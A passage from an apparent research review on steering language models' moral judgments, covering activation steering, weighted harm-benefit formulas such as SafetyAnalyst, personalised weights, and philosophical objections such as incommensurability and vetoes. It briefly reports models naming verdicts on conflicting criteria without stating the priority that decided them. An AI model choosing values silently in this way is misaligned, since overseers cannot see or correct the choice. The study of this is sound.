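| Pleasantness lowered, other-agency lowered | guilt and fear, with no anger |

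Appraisal theory predicts this pattern. People feel proud of pleasant things they caused themselves, but they can feel joy about something another person did.

The method worked in layers 9 to 11. In early layers, a strong push towards pleasantness could even make joy and pride rarer. In late layers, the probes could still read the appraisals from the hidden state, but steering had much less effect, apparently because the model had already selected an emotion.

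Tak and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether appraisals cause the model's choice of emotion. The two might only be correlated, or the emotions might influence the appraisals. One reason for doubt is that the directions for appraisals and emotions still overlapped somewhat at layer 9. The researchers removed only the overlap among the appraisals, so raising pleasantness may have added some joy directly. Removing the emotion directions from z as well would be a stricter test.

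### Moral foundations and a questionnaire

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five moral foundations, and as many about breaches of social convention. To get the steering direction for care, they subtracted the average hidden state for the convention scenarios from the average for the care scenarios, then scaled the result to a length of 1.

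Hidden states are much longer in some models than in others, so the researchers set α to a fraction ρ of the typical length of a hidden state in that layer. They tried seven values of ρ from −0.2 to 0.2 and tested whether a stronger push had a proportionally stronger effect. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, a rising straight line fitted the results well, with an R² of at least 0.9.

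However, they measured the effect with a questionnaire about general moral values, answered from 1 to 5. The models did not judge any cases. A model that agrees more strongly with statements about compassion might still give the carer the same verdict.

The effects also varied greatly in size. The slope was 2.62 for Mistral-7B's instruction-tuned version, which has had extra training to follow instructions, and 0.13 for the version without that training. At the largest push the scores therefore moved by

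2.62 × 0.2 = 0.52 points and 0.13 × 0.2 = 0.03 points.

The figure of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it looks because, for each combination, the researchers searched all the layers and kept the one with the steepest rising line among those that fitted well. A small push in almost any direction changes a network's output roughly in proportion to the size of the push, so a random direction might also pass in at least one of several dozen layers. Comparing the slopes with those of random directions would be more informative.

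Yu and colleagues also built directions from the ten sparse-autoencoder features closest to each foundation. These had a stronger effect than the averaged directions in 17 of 20 comparisons. But in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest push lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for an averaged direction. Averaged directions lowered the score by no more than 2.25 points in any of the 11 models tested, though doubling the push raised the largest loss to 5.2.

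Steering also affected answers outside the questionnaire. When the researchers moved models along a direction from authority to care, the models' answers to a question about their political views changed in the way that surveys of people would predict. Psychologists can take this as a sign that the direction captures something real, but it is a side effect for someone who wants to correct one moral feature in one case.

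### Sensitivity to context

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) measured models' choices in particular cases. Each dilemma offers one action that breaks a moral rule and one that doesn't, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages or refusing to. Variations of each dilemma spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with family.

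Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict about the original dilemmas shifted about as much as lenient ones. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on models but the smallest on the 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas. Its effect on people was 8.3 points, compared with 10.5 for vivid suffering and 12.2 for a family relationship.

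A model could also agree with people on the original dilemmas but respond to context differently, or disagree on the originals but respond to context similarly. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, yet its shifts across dilemmas correlated with theirs at 0.61 for vivid suffering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on 50%, but its correlation was 0.20.

The researchers then tried to control this sensitivity in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each type of variation they computed

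s = Σ wᵢ(h(variationᵢ) − h(originalᵢ)) / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is how much the variation raised the probability of breaking the rule in dilemma i, or zero if it lowered it. They added αs to the hidden state, with α between −5 and 5, then rescaled the result to its original length. On 32 dilemmas they had not used to compute s, a positive α increased the effect of context and a negative α reduced it.

At strongly negative settings, the model became less willing to break the rule than it had been in the original dilemma. Removing only the influence of the family relationship should have returned the model to its original answer, so the direction probably contains a general push for or against rule-breaking as well as the contextual feature. The weights make this likely, because they are larger for the dilemmas in which the model's choice changed most.

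Sauter and Schirmer also compared steering with a written instruction to ignore or emphasise the context. At its strongest settings, steering moved choices further than the instruction did in five of six comparisons. A larger shift isn't always better when the aim is to cancel an effect exactly, but α can be adjusted gradually, unlike an instruction. Steering lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 percentage points.

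### Moral content or the word "morally"

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) studied how 14 open models complete phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A part of the network that affects whether the next word is "justified" or "wrong" could be responding to moral content, to judgments of any kind, or just to the word "morally".

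To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only a few words, with one phrase better than the other by some standard.

| Standard | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent before a trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
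| Evidence | Verifying a statistic before citing it | Trusting a statistic before citing it |
| None, only description | A harvest after steady rain | A harvest after severe drought |

Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs. The researchers kept 227 pairs on which the raters largely agreed: 80 moral pairs, 107 about other norms (including aesthetic ones) and 40 descriptions. They showed the models every pair with and without the word "morally".

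The researchers had already used other pairs of phrases to find the ten attention heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral answers. To measure a head's effect, they copied its output from a run on the better version of a phrase into a run on the worse version and recorded how far the model's answer moved. They then divided each head's effect by the total for all heads, because some pairs produce larger effects across all heads.

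If the ten heads handled moral content, their share of the total should be larger for moral pairs than for pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it, so their share was about the same for cruelty as for bad manners. Without the word, their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads, so they weren't just detecting the word. Removing them eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in the ETHICS benchmark, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

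Steering gave a similar result. The researchers computed a direction from acceptable and unacceptable versions of the *non-moral* norm pairs. Adding it made all 14 models more favourable to moral acts, other conduct and things. A direction computed from examples about tents and party hosts can therefore make a model more favourable to mocking a crying child.

These controls weaken earlier claims to have found moral components by comparing moral text with neutral text. In Llama-3.2-1B, such a comparison picked out 442 of 512 attention heads. On average, the heads had 2.25 times as much effect on moral pairs as on neutral ones, but only 1.03 times as much as on other norm pairs with the same wording and answer words. The sparse-autoencoder features that seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally". They were 70% to 99% as active for descriptions such as "The harvest after a season of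 steady rain is morally" as for moral phrases, and nearly inactive when the word was missing.

This objection applies to the directions that Hu and colleagues computed, because each is the average for virtue minus the average for vice. A direction labelled "care" may therefore largely represent "good rather than bad". Yu and colleagues use a better comparison, social conventions. But a direction that separates moral from other topics does not necessarily control moral verdicts. When Liga and colleagues added such a direction, models more often called a matter moral when asked, but they also judged everything less favourably, not only the moral pairs.

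A general push towards "good" could explain only some of the findings on emotion. Raising pleasantness could be the same as such a push. But lowering other-agency turned anger into guilt, and a push along a good–bad scale can't explain that change because both emotions are unpleasant.

Liga and colleagues did find some specifically moral information, which was easy to read out but made little difference to the models' verdicts. When asked what a phrase is "a matter of", models gave the highest probability to the raters' standard 81% to 92% of the time. Removing or exchanging the direction for moral words in the eight smallest models weakened their preference for the morally better act by 2% to 11%. In seven of the eight, this affected other judgments less or not at all.

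These models had at most 14 billion parameters, and they completed short phrases instead of answering in a conversation. When they chose between options labelled A and B, only about half of the models were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets. The shared mechanism may therefore matter less for choices like those in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas.

### The geometry of moral directions

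The angle between two directions indicates how much steering one feature will also change another. Its cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty) on the OLMo family of open models. In the main model, the average cosine between two foundations was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic.

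If each direction has length 1, a push of 4 along care therefore moves the reading for another foundation by about

4 × 0.26 ≈ 1.

Subtracting the overlap, as Tak and colleagues did, would keep the other readings fixed. The overlap may be specifically moral or just emotional, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson leaves this open. The results from Liga and colleagues suggest that it could instead be a general sense of good and bad.

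Moral foundations theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity, but neither study of the geometry found that arrangement. Reblitz-Richardson most often found care grouped with sanctity, but six foundations were too few for the statistical test to rule out the predicted grouping. Yu and colleagues found sanctity far from everything else in 12 of 14 models, and fairness closer to authority than to care in 12 of 14. The two studies used different texts and measures, so the arrangement probably depends partly on the method.

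Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as evidence that morality has several foundations rather than all coming down to harm. That doesn't follow, because a model can distinguish disloyalty from impurity as topics and still judge both by how harmful they seem. Liga and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that could name the relevant standard but used the same components whatever the standard was.

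These directions represent conflicts between foundations less well. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on dilemmas. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. For a typical dilemma, the directions for the two conflicting foundations accounted for only about 12% of the dilemma's own direction, compared with 4% for two unrelated foundations. Steering care and authority separately would therefore miss most of what distinguishes such a dilemma in the hidden state.

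Directions can also depend on language. Hu and colleagues found that probes for care transferred about 28 percentage points better from Chinese sentences to English ones than from English to Chinese. For the virtue side of sanctity, transfer was about 30 points better from English to Chinese. A direction found with English stories would need retesting before use on Chinese cases.

### Compared with editing a written rating

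Suppose a reviewer thinks the carer's intent deserves a 3 instead of a 9. If a separate formula computes the verdict, the reviewer types 3 and the score falls by exactly 1.8. Steering has no natural unit, though an engineer could calibrate it with a probe. Adding αw to the hidden state changes the probe's reading by α(w·w), so the engineer would choose

α = −6 / (w·w).

The probe would now read 3, but the verdict could change by any amount, because nobody has specified how the later layers use that direction.

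Steering avoids the risk that a model will ignore an edited rating, but later layers may still bypass or overwrite the edit to the hidden state. Most of these experiments changed the hidden state only at the last word, so later layers could still draw on the unedited hidden states of earlier words. Tak and colleagues suggest that the middle layers overwrite changes made too early in the network.

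Editing a written rating affects one feature in one case. An engineer can also limit steering to one case, but it will affect every feature whose direction overlaps with the chosen one, and perhaps the model's general competence. Written ratings need only a prompt, while steering requires access to the hidden states, so outsiders can steer only models whose parameters are public.

The largest difference is who can check the change. A ward manager who reads "intent: 9" can go back to the notes and argue that the carer thought the purse was her own. The manager can't check 2,048 numbers against the notes in this way, and has to trust the label an engineer gave them. Specialists can get such labels wrong, and would have mislabelled the features that turned out to track the word "morally".

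Steering could still help check written ratings. An engineer could weaken the internal direction for intent, then have the model rate the carer and give its verdict. If the verdict softened while the written rating stayed at 9, the rating would not reflect what the verdict depends on.

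## Steering verdicts by changing the weights

A reviewer who disagrees with the verdict on the carer can change either a rating or a weight. Lowering her intent rating from 9 to 3 revises only the assessment of her, but a reviewer who lowers the weight of intent is claiming that intentions matter less, and that change affects everyone the system judges.

In a weighted sum, changing a rating c by δ changes one score by w × δ, where w is the feature's weight. Changing the weight by δ changes every score by c × δ, so the effect is largest in cases where the feature is rated highly.

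Suppose the reviewer thinks that morality is mainly about harm, and sets the weights to 0.8 for harm, 0.1 for intent, 0 for vulnerability and 0.1 for unfairness. The carer's score becomes

0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 + 0 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.7

and the verdict changes to "not wrong". The table applies both sets of weights to her and to two other invented cases, with the ratings in the order harm, intent, vulnerability, unfairness.

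| Case | Ratings | Original weights | Harm-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carer takes the money | 4, 9, 8, 6 | 6.7, wrong | 4.7, not wrong |
| A driver glances at a phone and badly injures a cyclist | 9, 1, 5, 2 | 4.4, not wrong | 7.5, wrong |
| A man poisons a colleague's tea, but she doesn't drink it | 0, 10, 5, 7 | 5.4, wrong | 1.7, not wrong |

The reviewer wanted leniency for the carer, but the change also excused attempted murder. Anyone who changes a weight should therefore recompute the verdicts on a varied set of old cases. This takes almost no computing, because it only means redoing the sum with the existing ratings.

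People with different values can also share one set of ratings. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms in language models' answers, records the harms first and applies "policy weights" afterwards, so each group can use its own weights. The ratings aren't purely factual, though, since people who disagree about who is vulnerable will dispute them too.

### SafetyAnalyst's tree and its 28 weights

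The most developed example of adjustable weights is SafetyAnalyst, which Li and colleagues built to decide whether a chatbot should answer a request. It judges requests rather than people's conduct, but the procedure is the same.

A language model first writes a *harm-benefit tree*, which lists everyone a helpful answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. It then labels each effect's likelihood (low, medium or high) and extent (minor, significant, substantial or major), and whether the effect is immediate. To make this affordable, the researchers had larger models write trees for about 19,000 prompts, then used those trees to train two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one for harms and one for benefits.

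A formula then adds up the effects:

H = Σ γ × W_action × W_likelihood × W_extent × W_immediacy

The score H is a sum over every effect of every action on every person or group. W_action is −1 for beneficial actions, so benefits lower H, and γ discounts benefits and delayed effects. A request is unsafe if H is above zero.

Of the 28 weights, 16 are for categories of harmful action, such as deception or child harm. Two set how much the likelihood of a harm matters, and three set how much its extent matters. Five set how much the likelihood and extent of benefits matter, and the last two are the discounts.

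The researchers fitted the weights to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts from a dataset called WildJailbreak, keeping every weight between 0 and 1. For a harmful prompt the loss is

−ln(1 / (1 + e^(−H)))

which shrinks as H rises. For harmless prompts the sign of H is presumably reversed. People can also set the weights by hand, which Li and colleagues call top-down adjustment, or refit them to labels from a particular community, which they call bottom-up.

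One of the paper's examples, the request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", scored −0.05, just on the safe side. The three largest harms all fell under deception and contributed 0.21, 0.07 and 0.07, while each of the three largest benefits contributed −0.13.

Either kind of edit can reverse this verdict. If a reviewer changes the likelihood of the second harm from medium to high, its contribution rises from 0.07 to about 0.21, because the fitted formula counts a medium likelihood about a third as much as a high one. The score becomes about 0.09, and the verdict changes to unsafe for this request only. If the reviewer instead raises the weight of deception by 20%, the contributions of the three harms grow by 0.07 in total and the score becomes at least 0.02. Every other request that involves deception also scores higher, including questions from people who train bank staff to spot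 fraud.

The choice of weights also limits what a user can adjust. Li and colleagues suggest that a business could raise the weight of financial loss, but none of the 28 weights is for financial loss, because it is a category of effect and only categories of action have weights. There is also no weight for who suffers the harm, so a user who wants harm to vulnerable people to count for more would have to extend the formula.

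### What the fitted weights mean

Defamation had the largest fitted weight, followed by child harm and self-harm. A benefit counted for 7.59% as much as a harm. Li and colleagues say the weights measure the safety values of whoever labelled the prompts.

Their own ablations make that doubtful. They randomly shuffled one kind of label across all the trees and measured how far the F1 score (out of 100) fell.

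| Labels shuffled | WildGuardTest, ordinary prompts | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 88.8 |
| Action category | 88.6 | 87.4 |
| Likelihood | 82.0 | 76.6 |
| Extent | 90.7 | 89.1 |
| Immediacy | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| All benefits | 89.9 | 88.5 |
| All harms | 78.6 | 76.6 |

Likelihood mattered a lot, but mixing up the categories of action lowered the score by only one or two points. Many other values for those 16 weights would probably have classified the prompts about as well, so the data are weak evidence of whether the labellers cared more about defamation than about child harm. These are also the weights that a community would most want to set for itself. Deliberately changing one can still reverse verdicts, as in the phishing case.

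The number of effects in the tree may matter more than their categories. Multiplying SafetyAnalyst's average numbers of stakeholders, actions and effects gives about 210 harmful effects for a harmful prompt and about 90 for a harmless one. Each effect adds to the score, and no weight controls how many the model lists. If the model lists more effects for requests it already classes as bad, that earlier judgment affects the verdict through the length of the list, and inspecting the weights would not reveal it.

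### Accuracy, cost and the quality of the ratings

Li and colleagues compared SafetyAnalyst with other specialised systems and with GPT-4, which they asked for a direct verdict, on six sets of prompts. Among the specialised systems, WildGuard, a language model trained to label prompts directly, came closest to SafetyAnalyst. The table gives F1 scores.

| | Average | SORRY-Bench | WildGuardTest, ordinary | WildGuardTest, adversarial |
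|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnalyst | 81.2 | 75.4 | 90.9 | 79.6 |
| WildGuard | 71.7 | 58.2 | 91.7 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, direct | 81.6 | 78.2 | 93.4 | 81.6 |

The 9.5-point lead over WildGuard comes almost entirely from SORRY-Bench, which supplies more than half of the prompts in the average. WildGuard missed many of SORRY-Bench's requests in Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil. If all six sets counted equally, WildGuard would be slightly ahead, at 87.0 against 86.6.

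WildGuardTest is also the only benchmark of the group that contains harmless prompts, so a system that called everything unsafe would score 100 on the others. On WildGuardTest, SafetyAnalyst did slightly worse than WildGuard on ordinary prompts and clearly worse on adversarial ones, which disguise a harmful request. Still, a formula with 28 weights was nearly as accurate as much less transparent systems.

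SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.22 for WildGuard, although running the harm and benefit models in parallel would roughly halve SafetyAnalyst's time.

The ratings were the weaker part. The researchers paid 126 people to check samples of the trees that SafetyAnalyst and the larger models had written. Excluding answers with no opinion, people judged SafetyAnalyst's choice of affected people plausible in 76.5% of answers and its likelihoods for harms reasonable in 73.4%, but they judged the harmful effects themselves plausible in only 54.4%. The researchers describe this as broad agreement, though people rejected the harms that the formula was adding up in nearly half of the answers.

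Changing the weights cannot add a harm that SafetyAnalyst left out of its tree. For example, one test prompt asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under a year old, which is dangerous, but the tree did not include any physical harm to the babies. The researchers attribute another error, on a request to explain self-harm without advocating it, to differing safety standards. In that case, a community could reasonably choose different weights.

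Li and colleagues fitted the weights to only one set of labels. They proposed refitting them for groups with different values but left the test to future work.

### Fitting the weights to one person

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, ran this kind of test with individuals. A hundred people in the United States each rated how harmful it would be to answer 150 prompts, many of them borderline. The researchers fitted SafetyAnalyst's weights to each person's ratings of 100 prompts, then used them to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. The table gives the mean absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1.

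| Method | Fitted to average ratings | Fitted to each person |
|---|---|---|
| Random predictions | 0.386 | – |
| SafetyAnalyst, fitted weights | 0.361 | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1, with a written profile of values | 0.260 | 0.233 |
| GPT-4.1, with 100 example ratings | 0.254 | 0.196 |

Personal weights reduced SafetyAnalyst's error by about 14%. But GPT-4.1 had a lower error (0.263) without any information about the person than SafetyAnalyst had with that person's ratings. Model size alone doesn't explain this, since a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model given the same examples reached an error of 0.209. SafetyAnalyst's formula may suit a yes-or-no decision better than a 100-point scale.

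The improvement may also come mostly from people's rating habits rather than their values. Some people give high ratings to everything, and personal weights can reflect this by making every harm count for more. A fairer test would first recalibrate the general predictions to each person.

The written profiles are a compromise between the two approaches. GPT-4.1 summarised a person's values from the example ratings, then predicted new ratings from the summary. A person can read and correct the profile, unlike the effect of 100 examples, but the predictions were less accurate. Because the profile goes into a prompt, the model's answer isn't guaranteed to follow from it.

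### Aiming at a moral profile

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, let each user set a target for every moral feature instead of a weight. A language model scores each possible answer to a question on six moral foundations, such as care, loyalty and authority. A formula then picks the answer whose scores are closest to the user's target:

distance = √(Σ (score − target)²)

Suppose the question is whether national security can justify the use of force. In this example, with invented scores, "never" gets 0.9 for care and 0.2 for authority, while "yes, when necessary" gets 0.4 and 0.8. A user whose target is 0.8 for care and 0.3 for authority is 0.14 away from "never" and 0.64 away from "yes". A user whose target is 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.81 away from "never" and 0.14 away from "yes". The system can store the scores and serve both users without running the language model again.

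Adams and colleagues tested this on Reddit questions with chatbot answers that crowd workers had labelled by foundation. On a sample of targets, the formula chose the right answer 58.1% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 58.9% with a 70-billion one. Putting the target in the prompt and letting the model choose gave 55.1% and 54.8%. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so neither method steered moral choices well. The 70-billion model did better, at 68.4%, when the features were qualities of writing such as verbosity. The distance formula is exact, so the errors must come from the scores or from noise in the labels that define the right answer.

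The distance treats all six foundations as equally important. Adams and colleagues leave uneven weights to future work, though the change to the formula would be small:

distance = √(Σ w × (score − target)²)

Instructions in a prompt are easier to write but less dependable. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tests instructions to express each of 32 values more or less strongly, at four levels of intensity. GPT-4.1 and several open models responded clearly to instructions to strengthen a value and moderately to instructions to weaken one, whereas Claude 4 and Phi-4 changed little, especially when told to weaken a value. A related benchmark, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), breaks clinical decisions into their consequences for four ethical principles, but its developers have yet to test whether instructions to reweight those principles change a model's decisions.

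### When nobody supplies the weights

If a prompt lists moral features without saying how to weigh them, the model has to supply the weights or decline to answer. Suppose it must say which of two acts is worse. A careless act has ratings of 8 for harm and 2 for intent, and a malicious act has 3 and 9. If harm has weight w and intent has weight 1 − w, the difference between their scores is

(8w + 2(1 − w)) − (3w + 9(1 − w)) = 12w − 7

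The careless act is worse if w is above 7/12 (about 0.58), and the malicious act is worse if w is below that. The ratings alone don't determine which act is worse, so a model that names one has made a choice about values, even if every rating is correct.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call this *silent value completion* when the judge doesn't state the choice. They studied it with judgments of written answers, not moral cases. In their main test, six open models saw which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, such as correctness and brevity. The prompt told them to withhold a verdict if the criteria conflicted, and not to use weights or majority votes. All six handled every case without a conflict correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Whenever a model chose the same answer with the order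 reversed, it chose the one that won on more criteria, as a majority vote would have.

Reasoning nearly eliminated this fault when the models were given the criterion scores, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgments. GPT-6.1-sol, a more capable model, also followed the rule every time when it read the answers themselves. But when the prompt no longer included instructions for handling conflicts, the model named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, and in 119 of those it gave no premise that would justify the choice.

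Nobody had told the model to abstain, so choosing wasn't a mistake, but a reader can't see which priority decided the result. The answer format may also have contributed to this, since GPT-6.1-sol stated its premise in 29 of 36 such verdicts in a smaller test that allowed explanations.

Pan and colleagues propose that people declare a range of acceptable weights, and that the system give a verdict only when every weight in the range leads to the same one. If the range for w is 0.6 to 0.8, the difference above runs from 0.2 to 2.6, so the careless act is worse. If the range is 0.4 to 0.7, the difference runs from −2.2 to 1.4, so the system should pass the case to a person.

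The range of weights can be based on a person's earlier choices. Pan and colleagues narrowed the range for each of 80 raters using up to four of that rater's past comparisons. For 78 of them, some set of weights fitted all the comparisons used. The narrower ranges settled 110 more comparisons out of 4,847, but 16 of the 106 new verdicts that could be checked (15%) went against the rater's own overall preference. The error rate was 0.7% for comparisons in which one answer was at least as good as the other on everything.

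Correct weights can also produce the wrong verdict when they are applied to someone else's ratings. When Pan and colleagues replaced each rater's scores with the average of three other people's, disagreement with that rater's overall preference rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. Some of this gap may come from a halo effect, in which raters' overall preferences influence their own scores. Even so, a system that lets users set their own weights but rates every case for them will often fail to match their verdicts.

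Missing priorities are common in AI training too. Human annotators usually pick the better of two answers. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare annotators' discretion with that of judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. Precedent and review constrain judges, whereas annotators leave no reasons for anyone to check. Developers also fill the gaps in different ways. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave 12 leading models more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. The models' responses diverged strongly on over 70,000 of them. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favour efficiency.

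A model's choices may not follow stable weights that could be inferred from them and then edited. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models choose the worse of two moral violations, covering seven principles such as fairness, loyalty and not causing physical harm. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking when the model had to choose the higher-ranked violation at least half the time. Only 8 fitted one when the threshold was 90%. Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

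Averaging all of a model's choices hid this, so four of the five models appeared to have a neat ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. The researchers used the models without reasoning and read only the first word of each answer, so models that reason first may be steadier. A formula that scores each act separately avoids the problem, because a ranking by score can't form a cycle and the formula doesn't use the order of presentation.

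### Values without a common scale

The deepest objection to weights is that some values can't be weighed against each other. Philosophers call such values *incommensurable*, meaning that they "lack a common measure" (Chang, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, 2013). *The Specification Trap* (2025) traces this objection to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin and applies it to AI. If mercy and justice have no common measure, there are no correct weights for 0.3 and 0.7 to estimate.

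One reply is that weights can be a policy instead of a measurement. A court may set a sentencing scale only to treat similar cases alike and let people see how, without believing that it has discovered how much remorse should offset injury. This defends the use of weights, but it means abandoning any claim that a score of 6.7 measures how wrong an act is.

Ranges of weights go further towards meeting the objection. Chang describes some options as *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. If two options were equal, any small improvement to one would make it better, but when they are on a par, a small improvement often doesn't. Ranges reproduce this, whereas a single weight would settle nearly every case. With w between 0.4 and 0.7, neither the careless nor the malicious act was clearly worse. If the harm of the careless act rises from 8 to 8.5, the difference becomes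 12.5w − 7, which runs from −2.0 to 1.75, so the case is still undecided.

*The Specification Trap* anticipates this reply. It argues that a system that has to act must eventually choose, either by a hidden weighting or arbitrarily, and that asking a person each time doesn't scale. This is a serious problem for a filter that must allow or block every request, but less serious for moral verdicts, where "these considerations conflict, and people weigh them differently" can be a useful answer.

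Learning the weights from people's choices can't show which values are incommensurable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that someone who picks one option today and the other tomorrow may find them equal, be unsure, or find them incommensurable. The record of choices looks the same in all three cases, so a system would need to ask the person which one applies. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that when several groups are involved, the weighing is also political, because the groups have different interests and unequal power.

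### Duties that work as vetoes

In a weighted sum, enough of one thing always makes up for another. But many people think it is wrong to frame an innocent man to prevent a riot, however big the riot. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to weighted sums for this reason. SafetyAnalyst's fitted formula is a weighted sum. It counts a benefit as 7.59% of a harm, so 14 benefits outweigh one comparable harm, and the trees for harmful prompts contain about 200 benefits. Li and colleagues themselves say that adding up harms and benefits won't be enough for safe decisions.

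A weighted sum can also rule out compromises. Suppose a hospital has three options and wants the least wrong one. The first has ratings of 0 for harm and 10 for unfairness, the second has 10 and 0, and the third has 6 and 6. With weight w on harm and 1 − w on unfairness, they score 10(1 − w), 10w and 6. One of the first two always scores 5 or less, so no weights give the third the lowest score, though many people would choose it. A rule that minimises the worst rating would select the third.

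The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two alternatives to free trade-offs, both from the philosopher James Griffin. One value *trumps* another if any amount of it, however small, outranks any amount of the other. *Discontinuity* is a weaker relation, in which enough of one value outranks any amount of the other.

Trumping corresponds to an ordered rule in which the most important feature decides which act is worse, and the next feature matters only if there is a tie. This is too rigid for fine-grained ratings, which rarely tie. If harm comes first, an accident with a harm rating of 4.1 counts as worse than a malicious attack with a rating of 4.0, and intent almost never matters. Coarse ratings such as "none", "moderate" and "severe" produce more ties, so later features affect more verdicts.

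Discontinuity corresponds to a threshold. For example, the reviewer with the harm-heavy weights could add a rule that any deliberate attempt to kill is wrong, and use the weighted sum for everything else. The reviewer would then condemn the poisoner without changing the verdict on the carer or the driver.

However, rating errors matter more when there is a threshold. If a harm rating of 9 or more triggers a veto, and rating errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, an act with a true rating of 7 will trigger the veto about 16% of the time. Under the original weights, the same two-point error would change the weighted sum by only 0.6. A cautious designer could send cases near the threshold to a person.

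Very large weights can sometimes imitate a veto. If two features have whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, weights of 11 and 1 make one point on the first feature outweigh ten on the second. This doesn't work in SafetyAnalyst, where the list of benefits has no fixed length and no weight can exceed 1. Pan and colleagues likewise say that vetoes and ordered priorities need separate rules.

### Steering towards bad values

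Li et al. and Adams et al. both warn that people could use their methods to align a system with harmful preferences. An employer, for example, could set the weight of unfairness to zero before asking whether a pay policy is wrong.

The two methods differ in how much damage this can do. If no weight can be negative, an act that is worse on every feature can never score better than its rival. A malicious user can at most make the system ignore a feature. A target profile has no such limit. A user who sets care to zero is asking for the least caring answer, and the distance formula will favor it. Adams and colleagues found that models steered by prompt did poorly with targets of zero for every foundation because they kept preferring more moral answers, while the formula did about as well on those targets as on high ones. They count this as an advantage, and it does help represent unusual moral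 views, but it also removes a safeguard.

An auditor can at least see when a user has set the explicit weight on "unfairness" to zero, whereas retraining a model to give unfairness less weight might leave no obvious trace. The auditor would still need to check the rating prompts, since a user could get the same result by defining unfairness so narrowly that nothing qualifies.

Designers can also limit the range of each weight, but the limits are moral choices too. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting what the limits exclude, who set them, and whether they suppress the views of some groups more than others. Even a modest limit can decide a case. Suppose a designer requires a weight of at least 0.1 for vulnerability, and the reviewer who cares mostly about harm takes it from the weight for harm. The carer's score is then

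0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.1

and the verdict is "wrong" again.
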